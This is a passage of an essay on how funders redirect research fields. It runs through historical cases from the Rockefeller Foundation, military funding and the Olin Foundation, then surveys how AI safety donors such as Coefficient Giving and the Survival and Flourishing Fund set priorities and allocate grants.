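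Myers used software to compare the text of each call with the earlier papers of the scientists who might answer it. The less similar they were, the more a scientist would have to change their research. He then looked at who applied to which calls, allowing for the number of likely competitors. If scientists with distant interests apply only when a call offers much more money, the extra money indicates how reluctant they are to change.

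Scientists find it very costly to change their research direction. Moving a scientist's research by one standard deviation took a fourfold increase in expected funding, meaning the size of the award multiplied by the chance of winning it. An early abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put this at an extra $1 million a year. One standard deviation is a small move. For a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, Myers says, it is roughly the difference between next testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys and testing a vaccine against the monkey equivalent of HIV. Scientists would expect about $4 million to change their research by 30%, according to Myers (2019), in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, which is more than any common type of NIH grant pays.

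Whether researchers applied for funding depended far more on how similar their work was to the call than on the money on offer. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity had about 100 times as much effect on applying as being at the 80th percentile.

Winning a targeted grant temporarily changed what scientists worked on. Myers compared applicants with equally good proposals whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call for proposals. Both differences faded after four to five years.

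These estimates come from biomedical scientists, who have spent years on specialised training and whose laboratory machines often cost more than $100,000 each. A graduate student has much less to give up. Funders who want to redirect a field will therefore probably get more for their money by finding people already inclined toward their priorities and training new ones than by trying to persuade professors to change direction. AI safety donors take the first approach when they pay for fieldbuilding. Still, Myers found that the extra cost of targeted grants may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue them.

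### Enlarging a field and bending it

Suppose an ocean institute employs 50 people who study currents and 50 who study fish. If a funder pays for another 50 to study currents, this enlarges the field, and fish research falls from half to a third of the total even though nobody has stopped studying fish. If the funder instead persuades 25 of the fish specialists to switch to currents, this redirects the field without enlarging it, and the institute will learn less about fish than it otherwise would have.

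Critics of a funder often point to the falling share, which is consistent with both explanations. To tell them apart, a historian needs to know how much fish research there would have been without the money. Nobody can observe that, so he has to estimate the funder's additionality, much as a donor does, but in retrospect. Growth can also change a field indirectly. If most of the jobs are in currents, students who might have studied fish will choose currents, and the institute's ship will have fewer days free for fishing nets.

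### Rockefeller money and molecular biology

In 1932 the Rockefeller Foundation, a charity funded by an oil fortune, hired the mathematician Warren Weaver to run its natural science programme. The foundation had already spent more than a decade building up physics and chemistry. By the end of 1933 it had decided to concentrate on biology instead.

The Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1958* (1958), which contains Weaver's own history of the programme, gives four reasons for favouring the life sciences. They would help people understand themselves, they were close to the foundation's existing work in medicine, they seemed ready for rapid progress, and they received less money than their promise deserved. So the decision combined a moral concern for human welfare with predictions about where research would succeed and judgements about what other funders were neglecting.

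Weaver also had firm views on method. He argued that physicists had learned to solve problems with two variables, such as the pressure and volume of a gas, and problems with billions, such as the average behaviour of atoms. Living things lay in between, with a moderate number of parts that all affected one another. He called this organized complexity. He wrote that you can take a spring out of a watch and study it, but you learn much less from a heart outside its animal. He hoped to make progress by applying the tools of physics and chemistry to living matter.

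The programme went through all five steps. Weaver first called it "vital essences", then "experimental biology", and in 1938 "molecular biology". According to the Rockefeller Archive Center's history of the programme, his staff looked for researchers whose work crossed disciplinary boundaries and persuaded them to take up biological questions. The programme made major grants to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and the universities of Copenhagen and Uppsala. The researchers it supported included Linus Pauling, who studied chemical bonds, and George Beadle and Edward Tatum, who studied how genes control metabolism.

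Instruments mattered as much as people. The historian Robert Kohler's *Partners in Science* (1991) describes how the foundation helped biologists obtain ultracentrifuges, which separate large molecules by spinning them, and X-ray equipment for working out their shapes. His earlier *A Policy for the Advancement of Science* (1978) portrays Weaver as a skilled manager of many fairly modest grants who did not intrude on the research itself. Weaver limited scientists' independence in choosing questions but left them free to do the work and publish it.

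Lily Kay, another historian, estimated in *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993) that the foundation spent about $25 million on molecular biology in the United States between 1932 and 1959. The book is best known for its more provocative argument that the foundation's leaders wanted a "science of man" to help experts manage human behaviour, and that their interest in social control had roots in eugenics, the movement to improve humanity by selective breeding. In Kay's account, this ambition led them to favour a biology that explained organisms from their molecules upwards, because understanding the smallest parts might make it possible to control the whole.

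The foundation's papers support much of this as an account of motives. Weaver used the phrase "science of man", and in a 1934 report to the trustees he asked whether genetics might allow people to breed superior humans. But a programme director who needs a budget has reason to promise his trustees great things. It is also harder to show that the ambition changed what scientists found. Kay emphasises that the programme concentrated on proteins, for instance, but most biochemists of the 1930s already thought that genes were probably made of protein, so they would have studied proteins whoever funded them.

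Historians also disagree about how much the foundation caused. The Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller Foundation establishes molecular biology* credits the foundation with "almost singlehandedly" rooting the field. The Roundtable is an association of donors, so it has good reason to favor this account. In *The Discourse of Physical Power and Biological Knowledge in the 1930s* (1982), Pnina Abir-Am argued nearly the opposite, that Weaver's policy mainly moved instruments from physics into biology and raised the standing of physical scientists. The foundation had declined to build an institute for a Cambridge group that included the biochemist Joseph Needham, though she considered the group's plans for combining the disciplines more original.

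Several historians replied in 1984. Robert Olby's reply, *The Sheriff and the Cowboys*, focused on Pauling and William Astbury, a British scientist whose laboratory took early X-ray pictures of DNA. Both had received Weaver's grants.

A list of successful grantees cannot show whether a foundation's money made the difference, because a foundation that supports a large share of the promising people in a small field will have supported most of the later prizewinners, whether or not they needed its money. Some of the Rockefeller Foundation's successes also had little to do with its plan. Erwin Chargaff, whose measurements of DNA helped James Watson and Francis Crick work out its structure, first received support in 1933 as a refugee from the Nazis, according to the foundation's own timeline.

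During the Depression of the 1930s, the Rockefeller Foundation was one of the few funders that would pay a chemist to study living cells. *A report on scientific branch creation*, a history of the foundation's programme, points out that scientists who moved into molecular biology from physics or biochemistry still considered it a gamble in the mid-1940s. By the 1950s government and industry were paying for molecular biology on a larger scale, and Weaver planned the foundation's withdrawal. Max Perutz's research on haemoglobin in Cambridge, for example, had Rockefeller support from 1939 and gained government support in 1947, when the British Medical Research Council set up the unit where Watson and Crick worked around his research.

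On this evidence, the foundation probably enlarged molecular biology and brought it forward by some years, though nobody can say how many. According to the same history, from 1933 the division funded quantitative biology "at the expense of all other scientific areas". Whether science as a whole lost anything depends on whether physicists and chemists found money elsewhere.

The foundation repeated the method with rice, where its influence is easier to see. When it began a programme on rice biotechnology in 1984, nobody had mapped the plant's DNA, and plant molecular biologists mostly worked on other species. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the foundation persuaded some reluctant laboratories to work on rice, trained researchers from countries that depended on the crop and started a journal. By 2000, more than 700 scientists from about 30 countries had taken part, and rice had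 become the standard plant for research on cereal genes. This is the foundation's own account, but few other funders could claim credit for those first years.

### What the armed forces wanted to know

Before the Second World War, American universities and foundations paid for most academic physics. By the late 1940s the armed forces and the Atomic Energy Commission, which built nuclear weapons, supplied nearly all the federal money for physical science at universities. Physicists generally thought this was a good bargain, because the officers who managed the grants asked for few immediate results.

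In *Behind Quantum Electronics* (1987), a long study of physics between 1940 and 1960, Paul Forman argued that the military was using physicists, who believed that they were using its money for their own purposes. In his view, their discipline had turned towards techniques and devices useful for national security while they kept an illusion of autonomy.

His main example was the research that produced the maser, a device that amplifies microwaves and led to the laser. The physicist Charles Townes worked on radar during the war, then studied molecules with microwaves at Columbia University, in a laboratory that the armed services funded. He thought of the maser in 1951, while he was in Washington for a meeting of a Navy-sponsored committee on producing shorter radio waves. No officer had told him to invent it, but his training, his equipment and the problem on his mind all came from military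 needs.

Daniel Kevles replied in *Cold War and Hot Physics* (1990) that Forman's argument assumes that physics has a true course it could stray from. He argued that physics is whatever physicists do, and that they have always responded to the society around them. Military and atomic energy money also paid for a wide range of research, including particle accelerators that had no military use. Leading physicists helped to design the government's security policy and advised it on what to fund, so they were more than passive recipients of its money.

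Kevles is right that nobody can identify an undistorted physics to use as a baseline. This is a problem for the claim that military money corrupted the subject. But Forman also made a more modest claim, that the mix of topics would have been different, which requires only a guess about the alternative. Without the Cold War, Congress would almost certainly have spent much less on physics. The National Science Foundation, the civilian agency for basic research, began only in 1950 and had a small budget for years. With less money, American physics would have been smaller, and probably less concerned with microwaves and electronics.

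The maser itself may not have needed American military support. Nikolai Basov and Aleksandr Prokhorov developed the same idea in Moscow at about the same time. Their government had military interests too, so this doesn't show what civilian-funded physics would have produced. But it does suggest that the invention was within reach of anyone with good microwave equipment.

Oceanography shows more clearly what a funder leaves out. Naomi Oreskes's *Science on a Mission* (2021) follows three American research institutions that depended heavily on the Navy during the Cold War. The Navy wanted to find enemy submarines and hide its own, mostly using sound. How far sound travels in the sea depends on the water's temperature, saltiness and pressure, so the Navy paid oceanographers to measure these in detail and to survey the sea floor. The oceanographers learned a great deal about the physics of the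 deep ocean.

They learned much less about marine life. Oreskes argues that they came to treat the ocean as something that sound and submarines pass through, much more than as a habitat. This gap caused trouble in the 1990s, when oceanographers proposed to measure global warming by sending loud, low-pitched sounds across the Pacific. Sound travels faster in warmer water, so a shorter trip would indicate warming. Members of the public asked whether the noise would harm whales. The project's scientists were poorly prepared to answer, because few researchers had studied the question.

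Some oceanographers had objected to the Navy's influence much earlier. In the early 1960s, a group at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in Massachusetts tried to remove the institution's director, complaining that military projects were crowding out basic research. They failed, and he stayed in the job until 1977.

The Navy's money may not have drawn oceanography away from biology. American oceanography before the war was small and poor, and research ships are expensive, so without the Navy there might have been just as little whale research and less of everything else. Biologists also sometimes gained from the Navy's purchases. The Navy paid for *Alvin*, a small submarine that could carry people to the deep sea floor, for its own purposes, and in 1966 used it to find a hydrogen bomb that an American aircraft had lost off Spain. In 1977 scientists in *Alvin* explored hot springs on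 the floor of the Pacific and found communities of animals that live on chemical energy instead of sunlight.

The Navy's secrecy is stronger evidence of harm, because it withheld knowledge that already existed. The Navy classified detailed charts of the sea floor, which geologists needed to test whether the continents move. Marie Tharp and Bruce Heezen, who mapped the ocean bed from soundings, published their maps as sketched landscapes partly because they could not publish precise depths. Oreskes argues that classification slowed the acceptance of plate tectonics, the theory that the earth's surface consists of moving plates. The Navy's restrictions on publishing deprived researchers outside the secret programmes of data that no increase in their own funding could replace.

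### The Olin Foundation and the economics of law

Law and economics applies economic reasoning to legal rules. Suppose a landowner could spend $1,000 on a fence that would prevent a 1% chance of a $50,000 injury. The expected loss is $500, so on a simple version of the theory he isn't negligent for not building the fence. Economists make similar arguments about contracts, fines and government regulation. In the movement's early decades, these arguments tended to favour free markets.

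The John M. Olin Foundation, whose money came from a chemicals and munitions business, was the most important donor to law and economics. Steven Teles tells its story in *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008). The foundation wanted more support for free markets and limited government in law schools, which it considered overwhelmingly liberal. Its executive director, James Piereson, later explained that a dean would have refused money for conservative constitutional law but would consider money for law and economics. The subject looked neutral, but Piereson thought it pushed people towards free markets.

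The foundation funded research centres at Harvard, Yale, Chicago, Stanford and other leading universities, which spent the money on workshops, fellowships and students. It generally let the professors decide what to write. Teles thinks its patience was important, because conservative donors had earlier funded law firms to fight cases in court, with little success.

Olin seems to have enlarged a field that already existed. Economists and lawyers at the University of Chicago had been developing it since the 1950s, and Richard Posner published its standard textbook in the early 1970s, before most of Olin's grants. Without the foundation the ideas would still have existed, but fewer elite law schools would have had centres devoted to them so soon. The foundation's values did not entirely control the result, because researchers can use a method to reach conclusions its funder dislikes. As the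 field grew, its research became more empirical and focused more on how real people depart from economic models, and its newer work supports free markets less consistently.

Teles also describes Olin's support for Henry Manne, a law professor who taught economics to judges. Manne's two-week course began in 1976. Judges stayed at a beachside hotel for free and could bring their families. The money came largely from corporations and pro-business foundations. By 1990, about 40% of federal judges had attended, including many appointed by Democratic presidents. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, a liberal who later joined the Supreme Court, praised the course for explaining statistics.

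### What the judges did afterwards

Courts are an unusually good place to measure a funder's influence, because judges cast votes and write down their reasons. Congress sets the number of judgeships, so a course for judges cannot enlarge the judiciary, and any effect must come from the same judges deciding cases differently.

*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2026) compares each judge's decisions before and after the course. Judges who attended differed from those who never did, so the main analysis covers only those who attended. It compares the change in judges who had just taken the course with the change in colleagues on the same court who had taken it earlier or would take it later. For much of the period, the course was oversubscribed and admitted judges in the order they applied, so the year a judge attended depended partly on how quickly they applied. Courts mostly assign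 cases at random, so trained judges are unlikely to have received different kinds of cases.

The data included about 200,000 appeals decided between 1970 and 2005 and about a million criminal sentences. Ash and colleagues scored how close each opinion's language was to a list of economic terms such as "externalities" and "transaction costs". Judges' use of such language rose by about 0.3 standard deviations after the course. Before 1987, when the ideas were newer to most judges, the increase was about half a standard deviation. The increase faded in the long run.

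The effect on votes lasted longer. Judges became 16–17 percentage points more likely to vote against federal agencies that regulate labour and the environment, two subjects on which the movement had heavily criticised government. In a smaller set of appeals, which experts had labelled as liberal or conservative, conservative votes in labour and regulation cases rose by an estimated 30 percentage points in the short run. Votes in other kinds of case did not clearly change.

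The direction of these effects is more credible than their size. In three of the four main versions of the analysis, judges already seem to have been turning against the agencies in the three years before they attended. Further adjustments remove this pattern, but Ash and colleagues accept that judges who were becoming more conservative may have chosen that moment to apply. The results on agencies and on language also disappear when the analysis gives equal weight to each case instead of each year a judge served. The study also cannot show how judges who never applied would have reacted.

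Estimates of how much the course contributed to the rise in judicial conservatism have varied widely. A draft quoted in Crooked Timber's *Law and Economics* (2018) put its share at 28–42%, but the later version puts it at 10%. To get the lower figure, Ash and colleagues multiplied a cautious estimate of the effect on each judge, 5 percentage points, by the 40% of appeal judges who attended. This gives 2 percentage points of a total rise of 20 between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s. Using the short-run estimate of 30 points instead would have given 60%. Even 10% is a lot for a two-week course, and it leaves out any influence on other judges through precedent.

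The course could have this effect while teaching only mainstream economics. Its lecturers included Paul Samuelson, a famous liberal economist, who by one account usually talked about personal investment. George Priest, who taught on the course regularly, recalled that Manne gave the liberal economists uncontroversial topics, such as basic supply and demand. Each lecture might have satisfied a fair-minded economist even though the programme as a whole leaned to one side.

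Whether the corporate donors got what they paid for is less clear. Manne had raised money by stressing antitrust law, which limits monopolies, and ten of the eleven companies he approached gave $10,000 within weeks. The study's short-run analysis covered only about 100 antitrust cases, and the results were too noisy to show much. The effect was clearer in criminal sentencing, which the course did not emphasise. Trained judges became about 6 percentage points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison, and 8 points more likely for crimes that did not involve drugs. The increase for drug crimes was smaller and could have been due to chance. Ash and colleagues suggest that the smaller increase reflects the influence of lecturers such as Milton Friedman, who started his talks by arguing for legalising recreational drugs.

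## What AI safety's donors believe and what they fund

Two donors who want to prevent an AI disaster can still fund very different work. One may expect dangerous systems within three years and the other within thirty. They may also disagree about whether companies should build such systems at all, or whether the systems could suffer. Most of the larger AI safety donors publish their views and many of their grants, so outsiders can compare the two.

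### Several moral outlooks in one budget

Coefficient Giving looks for causes that are important, neglected and tractable, but those criteria don't settle what counts as important. Someone who cares about distant future generations as much as about people alive today will usually rank catastrophic risks above malaria. Someone who thinks the suffering of chickens matters may rank factory farming above both. Holden Karnofsky, who then led the organisation, wrote in *Worldview Diversification* (2016) that it would put substantial money behind each outlook it found plausible, rather than follow only one.

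Suppose, for illustration, that a donor thinks there is a 10% chance that future generations matter as much as present ones. A dollar spent on preventing catastrophes does 50 times as much good as a dollar spent on malaria if they do, and half as much if they don't. On average, it does 5.45 times as much (0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 0.5). A donor who maximised expected good would therefore spend his whole budget on preventing catastrophes, at least until the best projects ran out, because of an outlook he thinks is probably wrong. A donor who diversifies would give that outlook a share of the budget and spend the rest on malaria, though he can't determine from evidence how large the share should be.

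Within each share, and sometimes between shares, Coefficient Giving's staff try to move money until the last dollar in each programme does about the same amount of good. In the organisation's March 2026 letter, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, argues that this rule keeps staff open to other people's strategies, because they should fund any project that meets their standard, whoever thought of it. He also acknowledges that the outlooks still compete for money.

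Catastrophic risk has been taking a growing share of Coefficient Giving's money. In 2025, AI safety and biosecurity together received about two-fifths of everything it gave, with $65 million going to biosecurity. By September 2026, it had already put over $150 million into biosecurity that year. It was on track to give away $2 billion in total, according to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). It also expected to commit $1 billion to AI safety, which would raise the two causes' combined share above half, although these totals mix promises with payments.

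Berger told Smith that Coefficient took up AI because it saw "a low probability, but a really big outcome". The recent growth seems to come more from changed beliefs about the facts than from changed values. Berger and Cari Tuna both came to AI from global health, and Berger at first doubted that the AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. Tuna told Stanford PACS that she changed her mind after watching AI progress year after year and trusting the colleagues closest to it, not because of any single argument.

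### What a shorter wait does to grants

Donors use "transformative AI" to mean AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. In September 2026 the head of Coefficient Giving's AI and biosecurity grantmaking wrote that it might arrive within a few years, citing rapid progress in capabilities, AI agents that write software, and AI companies' revenue growth. The grantmaking head acknowledged uncertainty about the timing and argued that most of Coefficient's AI work would be worth doing even if transformative AI took much longer.

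The expectation has still changed how Coefficient works. Most of the grants above $20 million that it has ever made for catastrophic risks date from 2026. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Coefficient took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that would draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. Staff encourage their strongest grantees to ask for more money, including for computing and higher salaries. One team plans specifically for the possibility that transformative AI arrives within a few years, while the others continue to hedge.

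Coefficient's main constraint is staff time, and a grant a hundred times larger doesn't take a hundred times as long to investigate. A grantmaker who can handle 20 grants a year can give away $4 million if each is worth $200,000, but $400 million if each is worth $20 million. A donor who needs to spend a growing fortune with a limited staff will therefore lean towards organisations that can absorb a lot of money, whatever he thinks about timelines. Coefficient also expects many new donors to enter the field, and wants organisations to hire and grow before the money arrives.

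Some of Coefficient's best early grants might look less attractive under short timelines. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a summer programme run by people connected with a Stanford student initiative. The programme became MATS, which started with five fellows and now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 researchers each. MATS reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. The programme needed years to grow, and few people would have predicted these results in 2019. In his March letter, Berger still preferred to help create organisations that could expand in 2027 and 2028, even if this meant spending less in 2026.

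### Jaan Tallinn's priorities and the S-process

Many of Jaan Tallinn's priorities would limit what AI companies can build. Among them, Manifund lists certification of data centres, speed limits, liability laws, mandatory labels, committees with a veto, and off-switches. Tallinn also wants to fund controls built into computer hardware and constructive uses of AI, such as tools that assist human intelligence. His 2025 grants fit these priorities fairly well and included about $1.6 million each for the AI Policy Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) classed 86% of the year's money as AI work and 7% as biosecurity.

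Tallinn leaves the choice of most of these projects to a system called the S-process, which combines the judgements of a dozen evaluators (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). For each applicant, an evaluator draws a curve showing how much good they think the next dollar would do, given how much the applicant already has.

Suppose an evaluator has $300,000 to divide between a theory group and a testing laboratory, and scores the value of each additional dollar to each. The theory group's score starts at 10 and falls steadily to zero at $500,000, while the laboratory's starts at 8 and falls steadily to zero at $400,000. If each dollar goes where the score is higher, the theory group gets the first $100,000, which lowers its score to 8. Both scores then fall at the same rate, so the two split the remaining $200,000 equally, and the group ends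 with $200,000 and the laboratory with $100,000.

Tallinn draws similar curves to show how much he wants to defer to each evaluator. Software then simulates different ways of dividing his money among the evaluators, and he can adjust the final amounts. Evaluators discuss applications during the round and may change their curves.

Under the S-process, one enthusiastic evaluator with a large enough budget can fund a project that the others think worthless. A committee that voted by majority would probably reject it. In 2025, evaluators on one panel recommended $1,561,000 for MIRI, those on a second recommended $46,000, and those on a third recommended nothing. Two members of the second panel, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, help run MIRI, which may explain part of the gap. But the first two panels were similarly split on the research group PIBBSS, for which the first recommended $1,002,000 and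 the second recommended $12,000.

Allocating money purely by individual evaluators' enthusiasm would disadvantage projects that many evaluators like moderately. So the S-process also includes a simulated evaluator, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which uses the average of all the evaluators' curves. It accounted for $676,000 of the $919,000 that the research organisation FAR AI received.

Many applicants also accepted some of their money as matching pledges, which pay out only if other people donate. These pledges made up more than a quarter of the 2025 total, including $1.39 million of MIRI's grant. Tallinn's organisation hopes the pledges will make its grantees less dependent on it.

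### The 2026 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators sit on three panels, called tracks, with six people on the Main Track and three each on the Freedom and Fairness Tracks. According to *S-Process Tracks* (2026), the fund added the latter two in 2024 because it considers both values crucial to humanity's survival and flourishing in the era of AI. The final sums have differed greatly from those planned.

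| Who recommended the money | Planned, 2025 | Actual, 2025 | Planned, 2026 | Actual, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $6–12M | $15.0M | $10–20M | $13.5M |
| Freedom Track | $2–4M | $14.0M | $2–4M | $31.2M |
| Fairness Track | $2–4M | $1.8M | $2–4M | $8.0M |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | no figure | $3.6M | no figure | $10.4M |

The table is better evidence of whose judgement the funders trusted than of what the projects were about. Evaluators may recommend any eligible applicant, so the table does not show that half of the 2026 money went to projects about freedom. In 2025, only $1.1 million went to applicants who had named freedom alone as their aim. Dustin Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder in 2026 and supplied $29 million of that year's $63 million.

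The round caused several disputes. Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the process, can refuse to handle grants that evaluators recommend, and it did so for some applications. It does not want to support people who spread messages advocating violence, or work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. Its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged that the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators.

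The company had asked a panel of nine outside organisations for opinions on 30–35 of the proposed grants. Early messages told evaluators that these organisations could approve or veto grants. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), those messages were mistaken and the panel only gave advice. But the company had recruited the panel from organisations it had funded or worked with. It named four members, three of which had received money in the 2025 round. Evaluators could see how many members opposed a grant but not which ones, so an applicant could not know whether a rival had opposed its grant.

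One of the Main Track evaluators criticised the whole system in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026). The work took much longer than the promised 30 hours, the software sometimes lost notes, and at least one experienced colleague had drawn curves that did not reflect his views. Evaluators also paid too little attention to whether Moskovitz's foundation would otherwise have filled a grantee's budget. If it would have, a grant from Tallinn adds nothing to the grantee's income and mainly saves Moskovitz money. The critic also complained about confusing rules meant to keep "advocacy" projects from taking a large share of the money. Those rules partly conflict with Tallinn's priorities, since speed limits and liability laws need campaigners.

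The critic still estimated that the fund's choices achieved more than half of what a better system could have with the same budget. Another evaluator, Zvi Mowshowitz, who first took part in 2021, praised the process in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) for discouraging attempts to game it. In response to the criticism, the company said that it had found only a few cases of lost text and that about 200 proposals had arrived, up from 120 the year before.

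The fund withdrew John Wentworth's grant a few days after the results. It objected to his public statements but raised no complaint about his research, which its evaluators had supported with $258,000 in 2025. Although the system was designed to gather independent judgements about projects, the funders could still reject a person.

### Three donors with other priorities

Macroscopic gives unusual attention to the relations between AI systems and to their welfare. Several of its founders had worked on preventing very large-scale suffering, and it has funded research on how advanced AI systems might cooperate instead of fighting. It also funds work against the misuse of AI. With the Astralis Foundation, it recently offered about $10 million for projects on what countries other than the United States and China can do about AI (Astralis Foundation, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, 2026).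 It finds most of its grantees itself and does not answer most unsolicited proposals.

Schmidt Sciences mainly funds university scientists. It is more optimistic about AI than the other donors in this section, since most of its AI money goes to beneficial uses and faster progress, and only a small part to safety. In early 2025 it announced 27 safety projects under a $10 million programme. Its 2026 calls for proposals covered trustworthy AI, the internal workings of models, and the behaviour of many AI agents together. Funding through calls suits researchers who have a university post and a question that fits the call, but it can be slow. By November, Schmidt had announced no winners from calls that closed between May and August.

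The Future of Life Institute puts much of its effort into changing public opinion. In 2015 it gave about $7 million to 37 research projects, in one of the field's first large grant programmes. Its eight grants for 2025 totalled almost the same amount, but $1 million went to the media company HITRECORD. In late 2026 it had paused its PhD fellowships, and its only open programme paid people who make online content about AI. The institute also promotes a "Pro-Human AI Declaration" and publishes an index that grades AI companies on safety.

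### Agent foundations

Agent foundations is the mathematical theory of idealised agents. A typical problem is how an agent could justifiably trust a more intelligent successor it has built when it can't predict what the successor will do. Supporters hope for results that would apply to any sufficiently capable AI, however it was built. Sceptics reply that theorems about ideal agents may be little help in understanding modern AI systems, which are large neural networks trained rather than designed from a theory.

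MIRI was long the main organisation doing this research. Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, even though Coefficient's technical advisers doubted the value of the work. In 2017, after an outside expert had judged one of MIRI's results very favourably, Coefficient gave it another $3.75 million over three years. Coefficient's staff remained sceptical on balance, but thought the research had some chance of proving extremely valuable. This is what one would expect from a donor that accepts many failures to find a few great successes.

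From about 2020, interest in the field moved towards experiments on large neural networks. In 2024, MIRI gave up most of its research to concentrate on policy and public communication, because its leaders no longer thought that technical work would succeed in time. The subject declined both because a donor left and because the researchers who knew it best lost confidence that it would produce results soon enough.

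Tallinn's fund kept some agent foundations research going. Seven of its 2025 grants went to people or groups working in that field or on closely related theory, including Wentworth and a programme led by Sam Eisenstat, formerly of MIRI. They totalled $1.67 million, about 5% of the round. Coefficient spent more than 90 times as much on technical safety research of all kinds that year. The Fairness Track evaluators recommended nothing for any of the seven, so their funding depended entirely on the other two panels and their average.

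Small grants to individuals are also easy to lose. Wentworth lost his in October 2026. The Long-Term Future Fund, which had often supported independent researchers, had closed in August, partly because of institutional difficulties with grants to individuals. The new Corrigibility Research Fund funds research on making AI systems accept correction, another old interest of MIRI's. In its first round, it divided $132,000 among eight of more than 100 applicants. Coefficient's grant for Tsimerman's institute is far larger than any of these sums and may bring mathematicians back to such questions, but the institute could just as well choose others.

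### The welfare of AI systems

Some philosophers and scientists study whether AI systems could have experiences, and what people would owe them if they did. In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, announced that it would stop funding a few areas that made up less than 5% of its yearly grants. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore the welfare of digital minds, but Good Ventures would not fund it. People who followed the changes reported that Good Ventures would also stop funding work on wild animals and on invertebrates such as farmed shrimp.

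Moskovitz's explanation was about his limited energy and had little to do with the cost of the grants. He said that he had to defend every cause to critics and answer questions about it, and that this was harder when he lacked conviction. For instance, he had thought for a long time about whether to fund insect welfare instead of the welfare of chickens, cows or pigs, but nobody had yet convinced him. He preferred to let someone who felt strongly about such causes take the lead.

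Few other donors could fund work on digital minds. Open Philanthropy invited people who wanted to fund research on the subject to get in touch. Macroscopic named AI welfare as one of its priorities, and Longview Philanthropy ran a private fund for digital minds, though the fund no longer had a working web page by November 2026. In October 2025 Good Ventures said it was open to supporting work on digital minds again. It also became willing to consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy projects.

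Oliver Habryka, who runs the website LessWrong, argued that, besides ending some grants, Moskovitz's decisions had made people at Open Philanthropy more cautious. Moskovitz accepted this but said he had not intended it. Staff who have seen a donor reject several unusual ideas may stop proposing them, and this effect would not show up in a list of grants.

Agent foundations lost much of its support because many people, including some of its own researchers, came to doubt that it would work in time. AI welfare lost support from its main donor because the donor's founder was not interested, although the staff were. When a field has one dominant donor, this second kind of loss is harder to predict because it can depend on how much criticism one person feels able to face.

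### Where money and research attention part

In 2026, one researcher compiled a dataset to try to measure the relation between money and research across the field. It covers 323 documented events between 2005 and June 2026, involving 129 people and organisations and 18 directions of research. The researcher recorded about $764 million in itemised grants and counted preprints (papers posted online before formal publication) by searching for key terms.

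The most surprising finding is that interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, produced about 37 times as many papers as predicted from its roughly $1.04 million in grants. The compiler calculated this prediction by multiplying each research direction's grant money by the field's average number of papers per dollar. Governance showed the opposite pattern, with funding rising from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, ahead of its publications.

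The dataset's compiler lists several caveats. The key terms catch unrelated papers and miss early work that used other names. The number of recorded events reflects how thoroughly someone searched, and recent years were easier to search. The dataset also combines government budgets with private grants, and its explanations of why research directions rose or fell are interpretation.

The figure of 37 is also hard to accept as a measure of neglect because the grant data are incomplete. The $764 million comes from only 79 entries, while Tallinn's fund alone recommended 88 grants in 2025. Some entries give a programme's total without a breakdown by subject, so any interpretability grants within them aren't counted as interpretability funding. The compiler also kept investments separate, including $50 million for the interpretability company Goodfire, and could not count the salaries of interpretability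 researchers at AI companies. The ratio therefore probably means that companies, investors and unlisted grants paid for most of this research. Governance has fewer papers partly because people who advise legislators have less reason to write them.

### The case against the donors

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. It has shaped much of AI safety, and Coefficient's founders and many of its early employees sympathised with it. Critics argue that donors connected to the movement prioritised speculative future disasters over harms that AI already causes, and that they built a closed community around this choice.

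Computer scientist Timnit Gebru and philosopher Émile Torres made the broadest version of the argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). They trace the ambition to build artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task, to a group of related movements that includes effective altruism, and trace those movements to eugenics. In their view, wealthy supporters funded efforts both to build such systems and to make them "safe", while existing AI harmed marginalised people. They also argue that engineers cannot test a system for safety if nobody has defined what it is for.

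*Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors, examines how the AI safety community produces knowledge through web forums, career advice, forecasts, research and prize competitions. The authors argue that these activities reinforce one another. A newcomer may meet the ideas on a forum, get career advice from people who share them, and then win a prize from judges who also share them.

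In October 2023, Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was using money from Open Philanthropy to fund fellows working on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics feared that the fellows would focus lawmakers on distant catastrophes and encourage licensing rules that could protect the largest AI companies from competition. Horizon denied having a policy agenda. In December, Politico reported that large technology companies also supported AI fellows in Congress, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

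Berger told Smith that the effective altruism label has "a lot of baggage" and that many of Coefficient's staff come from outside the movement. Coefficient still funds much of the movement's infrastructure. He defends unusual priorities as a proper use of philanthropy because neither voters nor customers will pay for some things that have a strong ethical case. He said Coefficient doesn't spend more on American democracy because the cause is less neglected. The same reasoning would lead a donor away from any harm that many organisations already work on.

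### Which charges the grants support

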